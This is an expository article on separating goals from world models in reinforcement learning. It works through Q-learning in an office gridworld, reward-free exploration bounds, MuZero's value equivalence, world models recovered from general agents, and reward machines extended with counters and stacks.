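# Modular decomposition of goals and world models in reinforcement learning

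## Reinforcement learning, goals and world models: the basics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward therefore defines the agent's goal. Many agents also build a world model, a representation of how the environment changes in response to their actions. A designer can treat the goal and the world model each as a single block, which researchers call monolithic. In modular decomposition, the designer instead assembles them from parts that people or learning algorithms can handle one at a time.

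### The decision problem

The standard description of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) writes as $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of environment states and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s, a, s')$ gives the number the agent receives for that step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history has no bearing on the next state or the reward. A reward that meets this condition is called Markovian.

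A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting keeps this sum finite in tasks that never end, and it favours getting rewards sooner. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent fifteen steps away and 0.84 to one seventeen steps away (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

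The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. For an optimal policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\bigr]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the states the action might lead to. The equation reduces a sum over an endless future to a relation between neighbouring states. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally by picking the action with the largest value in each state. The world model, $p$, and the goal, $r$, are separate terms in the equation, but $Q^*$ combines them into a single number for each state and action.

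### The office gridworld

Toro Icarte and colleagues test their methods in a small simulated office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it moves into a wall. Some cells are marked as coffee machines, a mail pick-up point, an office, four locations named A to D, or decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The agent gets coffee by entering a coffee cell, without a separate pick-up action, and delivers it by entering the office.

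Toro Icarte and colleagues define four tasks on this map: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. In the coffee task, the agent receives a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for everything else. Breaking a decoration ends the episode (one run from start to finish) with no reward. The original map has more than one coffee machine, and the nearest is not always on the quickest route to the office.

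Even the simple coffee task breaks the Markov assumption if the state is just the agent's position. Parac and colleagues trace a four-step run in which the agent starts at column 4, row 6, steps left onto the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back to the right, and then moves down twice to reach the office at (4,4), earning a reward of 1. If the agent had skipped the coffee and gone straight down, its last step, from (4,5) to (4,4), would have been the same, but the reward would have been 0. The reward therefore can't be a function of position and move alone.

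One remedy is to add information to the state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists poor state design among the things that can break the assumptions of an MDP. The office version in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this problem by telling the agent whether it is holding coffee and whether it is holding mail, which turns 108 positions into 432 states. Another remedy is to attach a reward machine, a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through the task.

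Researchers have also altered the office world in other ways. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025), the agent sometimes slips sideways, the map can be as large as 15 by 15 cells, and hitting a decoration incurs a penalty of 100. Two papers that report results on "the office world" may therefore have tested rather different problems.

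### Learning Q-values from experience

The agent usually starts without the transition probabilities, so it cannot simply solve the Bellman equation. Q-learning estimates the Q-values from experience. In its simplest form the agent keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. When action $a$ in state $s$ yields reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, the agent adjusts a single entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\bigr]$$

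The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. Toro Icarte and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ in the office, and they start every entry at 2, an optimistic value that makes untried actions look attractive. This example starts every entry at 0 to keep the arithmetic simple. When the agent, carrying coffee, steps down from (4,5) into the office, it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. There is no future value to add, so the entry for that step moves from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5.

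On its next delivery, the agent passes through (4,6). Moving down from there gives no reward, but the best entry at (4,5) is now 0.5. The target is therefore 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the entry for moving down from (4,6) rises from 0 to 0.225. One step later, the agent completes this second delivery, and the entry at (4,5) rises to 0.75. After many repetitions, the entry at (4,6) settles at 0.9 and the one at (4,5) at 1. The entry for leaving (4,6) without coffee, on the four-step route via the machine, settles at 0.9³, or 0.729.

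Value thus spreads backwards from the reward by roughly one cell per episode. Murphy works through the same pattern in a corridor of five cells with $\alpha = 1$, where the cell beside the goal reaches its correct value of 1 in the first episode, the next cell reaches 0.9 in the second, and the one after that reaches 0.81 in the third. This is slow in a long task with a single reward at the end, and the agent must first find the reward by chance. These difficulties are much of the reason for splitting goals into parts.

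Tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The agent therefore has to explore. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Toro Icarte and colleagues set ε to 0.1.

The target in Q-learning contains the best next action, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. So the table comes to describe the optimal policy even while the agent wanders. Learning about one policy from the behaviour of another is off-policy learning. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the next action $a'$ that the agent's own policy selects:

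$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\bigr]$$

Sarsa's values describe the policy the agent is following, including its random missteps. Suppose the agent is about to enter a cell next to a decoration, where the four actions are worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0, and the last one breaks the decoration. The Q-learning target for entering that cell is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With ε at 0.1, each of the three inferior actions has a 2.5 percent chance, so the Sarsa target averages about 0.78. If breaking the decoration gives a reward of −100, as in the harsher version of the office, the Sarsa average drops to about −1.47 while the Q-learning target stays at 0.81. The tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* shows the same contrast at a cliff edge, where Sarsa steers the agent away from the drop and Q-learning finds the shorter path along it. Another tutorial, *TD Learning*,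 notes that the shorter path is optimal once exploration stops but risky until then.

Off-policy learning matters for modular agents because one stream of experience can train several modules at once. While the agent walks to the coffee machine, its steps can also update a second table of values for reaching the mail. Sarsa cannot learn the mail values this way, because it learns the values of the policy that chose the steps, and here that is the policy for getting coffee.

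When there are too many states to list, a neural network has to replace the table, and the convergence guarantee for tables does not carry over. Murphy describes the "deadly triad" of function approximation, off-policy data, and targets that the learner computes from its own estimates, which can together make learning unstable. In a classic seven-state example, every reward and every correct state value is 0, yet the parameters of the value estimate grow without limit.

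### Learning with and without a world model

Q-learning and Sarsa are model-free methods, meaning they store values but no record of where actions lead. A model-based agent estimates $p$ and $r$ from experience, then computes a policy from those estimates, either by solving the Bellman equation or by simulating possible futures before it acts.

One way to solve the equation is value iteration, which starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error falls by at least 90% within 22 sweeps. The sweeps require no steps in the real environment, which makes model-based learning attractive where interaction is expensive, as with a physical robot. However, any mistake in the learned model carries over into the policy.

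The two approaches also differ in how much must be relearned when the goal moves. If someone moves the office to another cell, most entries in a model-free table become wrong, because each combines the walls, the distances and the location of the reward in one number. A model of the walls and moves is still correct, and only the goal needs changing.

### What counts as a module

In the office example, the map behaves as a module. A module is a part of a goal specification, value function or world model that a designer or learning algorithm can define, learn or replace without changing the other parts. A single entry in a Q-table is not a module, because changing one reward forces changes in the entries for all the states that lead to it.

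*Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) describes a spectrum from monolithic to modular systems. In its account, the parts of a decomposable system behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Because the parts are not fully independent, treating them as separate can be harmless over ten steps but cause serious errors over a thousand.

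A reinforcement learning agent can be modular in three ways. First, its goal can be separate from its world model, so that it keeps its map of the office when its task changes from delivering coffee to patrolling. Second, the goal can be divided into parts. A reward machine records the stages of a task, such as before and after the agent gets the coffee, while reward decomposition splits the reward into terms that add up, such as a bonus for delivery and a penalty for breakage. Third, the world model can be divided into parts. For example, whether the agent holds mail after a step depends on where it has moved and whether it held mail before, but not on coffee. An MDP whose state is a list of variables with such limited dependencies is called a factored MDP.

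A designer can make any one of these splits without the others. Mohan and colleagues also distinguish decomposing the problem from decomposing the solution. A task may be divided into separate parts while the agent learns one undivided network for all of it.

### Three measures

Sample efficiency is how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Mohan and colleagues call one method more sample-efficient than another if it earns more reward after the same number of steps. They also give a stricter definition from learning theory, in which the more efficient method has fewer steps where the value of its policy falls short of the optimal value by more than some margin. In practice, researchers compare learning curves. For their multitask office experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran 60 independent trials, scaled the average reward per step so that an optimal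 policy scores 1, and plotted the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Repeated trials are necessary because results in this field vary a lot between runs. These curves count steps in the environment but leave out computing time, and the more sample-efficient methods in Toro Icarte and colleagues' paper also took longer to run.

Transfer is the use of what an agent learned on earlier tasks to do a new one with little or no further training. Mohan and colleagues measure it by the gap between an agent's return on the task it trained on and its return on the new one, either with no further training (zero-shot) or after a few updates (few-shot). The gap can flatter a poor agent, since one that fails at both tasks has a gap of zero. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists measures that compare learning with transfer against learning from scratch:

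- jumpstart, the improvement in performance at the very start of the new task;
- time to threshold, how much sooner the agent reaches a chosen level of return;
- asymptotic performance, the level at which learning ends up;
- total reward ratio, which compares the reward the agent accumulates up to a fixed stopping point.

Definitions vary between papers. For instance, *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) uses "jumpstart" to mean the starting performance itself, without subtracting a baseline. More importantly, strong transfer counts the time spent training on earlier tasks, while weak transfer does not. An agent that trains for a million steps on the coffee task and then learns the mail task in a thousand does very well by the weak standard, but by the strong standard it may have been better off starting with mail.

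Interpretability, the degree to which people can understand how an agent works, is the hardest of the three to measure. Mohan and colleagues offer no formal metric for it because, they argue, any metric may be subjective. They rely on older criteria, such as whether a person could simulate the system's workings and whether each part makes intuitive sense by itself. The most direct test is to ask people, as the human study in *ReShap* (2026) does. Participants see states from Atari games together with a readable version of the agent's policy, and try to predict the agent's action. They also watch clips of the agents playing and rate how much they trust them on a five-point scale. The prediction task is better evidence of understanding, because people can trust an agent they do not understand.

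Studies with human evaluators are expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring how much time and memory a policy takes to run instead. This is cheaper and repeatable, but it measures only how simple a policy is. A short program full of meaningless variable names would score well even if people found it hard to understand.

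## Separating the goal from the world model

The argument for reusing a world model when the goal changes has three premises: the transition probabilities $p$ stay the same when the reward $r$ changes, the estimate $\hat p$ is accurate in the states the agent will reach when pursuing the new goal, and the agent has the computing resources to plan a policy from $\hat p$ and the new $r$. If all three are true, the agent needs computing time but no new experience to adapt to a new goal.

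Planning takes little computation in the small office, where one sweep of value iteration over 108 positions and four actions requires 432 short calculations. Learning an accurate world model is harder, because an agent that has only fetched coffee may have little data on the far side of the map.

### Exploring before the goal is known

In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) split learning into two phases to determine how much experience would make a model good enough for any goal. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes of $H$ steps each and records what happens, without receiving any reward. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must return a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

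Their algorithm sets the agent a series of artificial goals, one for each state and time step. For each goal, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm until it has policies that get there. It then follows policies drawn at random from all those it has learned and counts how often each action in each state led to each next state. Those frequencies are $\hat p$, which any standard planner can use.

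No amount of exploring gives good estimates for a state that the agent can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues therefore ignore states that every policy reaches with only a tiny probability, since such states barely affect anyone's return. This turns the accuracy premise into something weaker and more exact. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $r$, the expected return in the learned model must be close to the real one:

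$$\bigl|\hat V^{\pi}(r) - V^{\pi}(r)\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

If this holds, the optimal policy in the model is at most $2\epsilon$ worse in the real environment than the optimal policy there, because the model's value estimate is at most $\epsilon$ too low for the policy that is optimal in the real environment and at most $\epsilon$ too high for the policy that is optimal in the model.

The price is an extra factor of $S$, the number of states. Jin and colleagues proved that any such method needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, while learning for one known reward takes about $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. Their own algorithm needs about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$, which left a gap in the powers of $H$. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed it for environments whose transition probabilities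 can differ from one time step to the next. The leading terms, without constants and logarithms, are now:

| What the agent knows while exploring | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| The one reward it will face | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| A limited set of possible rewards | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Nothing about the reward | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |

The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. Suppose an action leads at random to one of a hundred rooms. If the agent already knows the reward in each room, it needs to estimate only one number, the action's average reward. If it learns the rewards later, they may be in exactly the rooms whose frequencies it has overestimated, so it needs to estimate the whole distribution. Jin and colleagues' lower bound uses an environment with many such actions. The office is much easier to learn because its moves are deterministic in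 the original version, so trying each action once in each position reveals the entire map.

Learning separately for each of $N$ goals takes about $N$ times as much data as learning for one, so in the worst case exploring once for all goals saves data only when there are more than about $S$ of them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who wants one robot arm to do dozens of jobs. Dozens is far fewer than the number of states a robot arm can be in. But the engineer could probably list the jobs beforehand, and then the extra factor goes away. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a result in which the data needed for $N$ candidate rewards grows only with $\log N$. The extra factor can also disappear when the environment has more structure, as *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows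 for linear MDPs, in which transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features.

### Separate networks for dynamics and reward

These guarantees are for environments small enough to tabulate. *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) was an early attempt to get the same benefit from neural networks. Its dynamics module has an encoder, which compresses the state into a vector, and a forward model, which predicts the next vector from the current one and an action. A decoder reconstructs the state, and an inverse model predicts which action connected two successive vectors. The module trains on random behaviour, without rewards. A separate reward module then learns a policy and a value function on top of the frozen encoder.

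One test of transfer on simulated robots reversed the reward, so that a robot trained to move forwards had to go backwards and a more negative score was better. On the four-legged Ant, the decoupled agent reached −908, while A3C, a standard model-free method of the time, reached −11.8 after fine-tuning on the new task. Another test made the robot's joints denser and more heavily damped instead of reversing the reward. The decoupled agent kept its encoder, retrained its forward and inverse models, and scored 793, compared with 50 for fine-tuned A3C.

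The separation itself seems to have helped. On the original Ant task, an agent with a pre-trained encoder scored 508, while one that trained both modules together scored 54. The inverse model mattered more than the forward model, since the score fell to 80.5 without the inverse model and to 281 without the forward model.

But this is weaker than the reuse argument implies. In the robot tests, the reward module still had to learn each new task by acting in the environment, and Zhang and colleagues say that their method is not model-based. Only a good way of describing the state carried over to the new tasks. Their maze experiment came closer to the argument, because the agent used its forward model to look three steps ahead. It learned to reach two new goals faster than A3C, including one in a different room from its earlier training goals, but it still needed practice.

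### Where reuse breaks down

A sharper test of reuse changes only one reward. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified it and ran it on several model-based agents. The environment has two end points. Initially the first gives a reward of 4 and the second gives 2, so the agent should head for the first from most places. Then the first end point's reward drops to 1, and the agent trains while confined to a small zone around it. The effects of the agent's actions don't change. An agent with a sound model should learn the new reward, replan, and head for the second end point from everywhere outside the zone.

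Three simple model-based agents learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed. It predicted one step ahead and updated the values of states picked at random from the whole map. A second agent had the same kind of model but updated only the state it was in, so the lower values never spread beyond the zone. Computationally feasible planning can therefore still fail if it updates the wrong states.

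The third agent's model predicted two steps ahead from only the current state and action. The second step also depends on the agent's next action, so the model's predictions reflected the agent's old habit of heading for the first end point. They mixed the dynamics with a policy for the old goal, even though the model was not designed to include a goal.

PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn neural world models from images, also failed when steering a simulated two-jointed arm. With a large store of past experience, DreamerV2 kept learning from outdated rewards and overestimated the reward at the first end point. When the researchers cleared the store, it predicted that reward correctly but lost its reward predictions for the rest of the space, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Two later papers propose remedies. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment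 Changes* (2023) discards old data selectively by location, and *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) replaces the single model with partial ones.

These neural failures are only partial evidence against the reuse argument. DreamerV2's errors were in its learned reward, and the agents had to discover the change themselves. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the agent receives the whole new reward function, so it doesn't have to discover the change or learn the reward.

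A world model can fail to carry over to a new setting even when the dynamics stay the same, if it describes them in terms specific to the old setting. *Before We Adapt* (2026) trained two model-based agents in one room of a four-room environment and found that their one-step prediction error in the other rooms depended strongly on how the observations represented the room. Some of the tests moved the same layout to a new position. A model that has stored "moving up from (4,5) hits a wall" can't use that fact once the wall is ten columns to the right, even though walls still work the same way. The state also has to contain whatever the goal refers to. For example, a model that tracks only position can't plan a coffee delivery. A goal written in one model's terms may also lose its meaning when another model replaces it.

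Recent robotics work shows how well a general world model transfers to new settings. The world model in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) made usable predictions on most of four unseen groups of simulated manipulation tasks, but did badly on the group with entirely new objects. *World Action Planner* (2026) instead updates its world model with a little data from the new environment. The robot collects 50 exploratory runs there, without human demonstrations, and the model is updated on them before the robot plans.

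### Models that keep only what one reward needs

Some world models are specific to a goal by design. MuZero, a system that reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, has one network that encodes the current observation as a learned vector called a latent state. A second network takes a latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third predicts the value of a latent state and the policy to follow there. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with real rewards and the results of MuZero's own search, but never compares a predicted next state with the real one.

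The theory behind this is value equivalence. For a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns values to states, one step of the Bellman equation gives

$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi} v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s') \,\bigr]$$

A model is value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if it gives the same Bellman update as the real environment for every pairing of a policy with a value function, though it may be wrong about everything else. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) interprets MuZero's training in these terms.

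In the version of the office with 432 states, the agent can tell whether it is holding mail. This makes no difference to the coffee task, so a model could merge each pair of states that differ only in whether the agent is holding mail, leaving 216 states, and still give every coffee policy its correct value. If the task then changed to delivering mail, planning with this model would fail because it would not record whether the agent is holding mail. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) describes the same weakness in neural world models generally, whose latent states tend to be tied to the training task.

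A model can leave out less as it has to support more policies and value functions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until it contains only the true dynamics.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how accurately MuZero's model predicts value. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were accurate only over short horizons and got worse as the horizon grew. When the researchers ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to take it, they found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also misjudged the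 better policies the same agent learned later.

This limits what planning can achieve. MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed that guidance, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in the other two environments. They conclude that the policy network keeps the search where the model is reliable.

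*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) also found that predictions got worse over longer simulations in two board games and three Atari games, but that planning could correct for the errors. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be good enough for the game it was trained on and poor for anything else. Neither study gave MuZero a new reward. A new reward would usually require behaviour the agent rarely tried, which is where He and colleagues found the largest errors. The policy network would also steer the search back towards the old goal.

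### World models inside policies

Goals and world models can also be hard to separate in an agent with no explicit model, because the agent may still contain an implicit one if it can reach enough different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other. The office meets this last condition only without its decorations, since breaking one ends the episode. The agent takes a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The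 agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance.

Under these assumptions, someone who can only set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose the floor is slippery and moving up from a certain cell works with probability 0.8, but the observer doesn't know this probability. The agent must try the move ten times, returning to the cell each time. It can aim for either more than $r$ successes or at most $r$, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. With $r = 7$, "more than 7" has a probability of 0.68, so a good agent chooses it. With $r = 8$, "more than 8" has a probability of only 0.38, so the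 agent switches to "at most 8". Switching at 8 out of 10 suggests that the move works with a probability of about 0.8. A less competent agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate, but requiring more attempts improves it.

Under this bound, deeper goals can compensate for a less competent agent. For a transition with probability 0.5, a perfect agent at depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.07. At a failure rate of 0.9, the limit rises to 0.22, and the goals must be about ten times as deep to bring it back to 0.07. For rare events, the possible error is larger relative to the true probability. If that probability is 0.01, the error for a perfect agent at depth 101 could be as large as 0.014, so the agent might not have learned that the event can happen at all.

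The theorem doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to get it there. It doesn't need to know whether that likelihood is 0.9 or 0.3, so the probabilities can't be determined from its choices. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can recover a world model from such an agent's policy.

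They also tried the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, training agents on increasing amounts of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents managed deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, though the environment was tiny.

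Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could choose between the two bets by tossing a coin, and its choices would carry no information. The result also covers agents that can't see the full state, but in that case it requires goals that refer to the hidden states, and an agent might achieve such a goal without being able to tell. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

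A world model is not a module just because an observer can recover it from a policy. If someone moves a wall in the office, the agent has no separate map to correct. The observer would have to extract the transition probabilities bet by bet, change the ones near the wall, and plan again with the new probabilities.

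## Reward machines: definition and expressive power

A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task. It reads high-level events and determines the reward at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines because someone has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent.

### The formal definition

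The designer first chooses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of events, each of which is true or false at any given step. In the office, the events are reaching coffee, the mail, the office, a decoration, or one of the locations A to D. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ detects which events are true when action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. Its output is a set of events, and on most steps the set is empty. A reward machine is a tuple

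$$\mathcal{R} = \langle U, u_0, F, \delta_u, \delta_r \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $U$ is a finite set of machine states, and $u_0$ is the one where every episode starts.
- $F$ is a set of terminal states, separate from $U$, that end the task. It is empty for tasks that never end.
- $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$ is the transition function. It takes the current machine state and the set of events that are true, and gives the next machine state. ($2^{\mathcal{P}}$ is the collection of all sets of events.)
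- $\delta_r : U \to [S \times A \times S \to \mathbb{R}]$ gives each machine state its own reward function over environment steps.

In a simple reward machine, $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$ outputs a number instead of a function, so the reward depends only on the machine state and the events. That is enough for the office example. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the full version for a simulated running robot that gets a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points and a small penalty at every step for the force it applies to its joints. The penalty depends on the action, which the events don't record.

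### The coffee machine

The task "deliver coffee without breaking a decoration" needs two machine states and an end state. The agent has no coffee in $u_0$ and has coffee in $u_1$.

| Machine state | Events at this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ | neither coffee nor a decoration | $u_0$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | coffee | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_0$ | decoration | end | 0 |
| $u_1$ | neither the office nor a decoration | $u_1$ | 0 |
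| $u_1$ | office | end | 1 |
| $u_1$ | decoration | end | 0 |

In the four-step delivery that starts at (4,6), the agent first steps left onto the coffee machine at (3,6), and the coffee event moves the reward machine from $u_0$ to $u_1$. Stepping back to (4,6) and then down to (4,5) triggers no events, so the reward machine stays in $u_1$ and outputs 0 both times. The last step, to (4,4), triggers the office event, so the reward machine outputs 1 and the episode ends.

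In a failed episode, the agent collects the coffee but then steps on a decoration. The machine moves from $u_1$ to the end state with a reward of 0, and the episode ends. Walking into the office without coffee doesn't end the episode. The machine has no transition for the office event in $u_0$, so it stays in that state and the agent can still get the coffee.

The reward for moving from (4,5) to (4,4) depends on the machine state as well as the agent's position and action. During this move, the machine is in $u_1$ if the agent has coffee and in $u_0$ if it doesn't.

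This is the idea behind the product MDP, whose states are pairs $\langle s,u \rangle$ of an environment state and a machine state. While the task is running, its transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s',u' \rangle \mid \langle s,u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and its reward is $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$. The environment moves as before, and the machine state follows from the events. Both the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, so the reward is Markovian again. With 108 positions and two machine states, the office has 216 such pairs. A policy earns the same expected return in the product MDP as in the office with the machine attached, so any standard learning algorithm can run on the pairs.

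Switching to the patrol task would change $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$ but not $p$. If the office moved to another cell, the reward machine for the coffee task would still be correct, but the labelling function would need updating.

### What a finite machine can express

A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward: the designer sets $\delta_r(u_0)$ equal to $r$, and the machine never leaves $u_0$. With more states, it can also reward the same step differently after different histories, provided that regular expressions can tell those histories apart. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequence, choice and repetition. The successful coffee episodes match

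$$x^* \; c \; y^* \; o$$

where $x$ is any step without coffee or a decoration, $c$ is a step that reaches coffee, $y$ is any step without the office or a decoration, and $o$ is a step that reaches the office. The star means "any number of times, including none". Patterns of this kind cover sequences, loops, conditions and safety rules.

Reward machines can't express tasks that require unbounded counting. Suppose a task asks the agent to visit A as often as it likes and then visit C exactly as many times. A machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of the eleven counts from 0 to 10 visits to A. If those counts are 3 and 8, the machine will reward later visits to C identically in both cases, although the agent should make three visits in one case and eight in the other. Adding states only raises the count at which this happens. A reward machine can count to a fixed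 number, since "visit A three times" needs only one state for each number of visits so far.

### Counters and stacks

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to reward machines. A transition can add to or subtract from a counter, and it can depend on whether the counter is zero, but not otherwise on its value. In the paper's example, a cell shows the letter A for a random number of visits, $N$, and then changes to B. The agent must see A $N$ times, B once, and then C $N$ times.

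Two machine states and one counter are enough to reward $N$ As followed by one B and $N$ Cs. In $u_0$, each A adds 1 to the counter, and B moves the machine to $u_1$. In $u_1$, each C subtracts 1, and when the counter reaches zero the machine ends the task with a reward of 1. For $N = 2$, the sequence A, A, B, C, C takes the counter through 1, 2, 2, 1, 0.

If episodes have a maximum length, the count is bounded, and an ordinary reward machine could handle the task with separate states for each count. In that case the counter shortens the description but doesn't reduce how much the agent has to learn. The states of the product include the counter's value, so the agent must still learn what to do at each count.

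Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, instead added a stack, a list in which the machine can read and change only the top item. In their main example, the agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by the same path. As the agent goes in, the machine adds each move to the stack. On the way out, the machine removes the top item if the agent's move is its opposite.

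One stack can express strictly more tasks than one counter. Two counters can express more still, because they can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. But a policy that takes the whole stack as input must treat each possible stack as a separate situation, and with four directions and up to ten moves there are 1,398,101 of them. A policy that takes only the top item has five cases to handle, the four directions and an empty stack. In the maze, the top item is all the agent needs to choose its next step back.

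In experiments on mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, the agent that saw only the top item of the stack learned all three, while the agent that saw the full stack learned only the smallest. A counter-based agent using ordinary Q-learning also learned only the smallest. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the counter had to store the whole path as one enormous number, and Varricchione and colleagues think episodes hit their time limit while the machine was still updating it. On the A, B and C task, a counter-based agent did about as well as the best stack-based one.

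In a delivery task with several locations of each type, agents trained with a hierarchical method learned faster when they could see the top two items instead of only the top one. Varricchione and colleagues suggest that seeing both let the agents choose a location with the following delivery in mind.

### Goals that Markovian rewards cannot express

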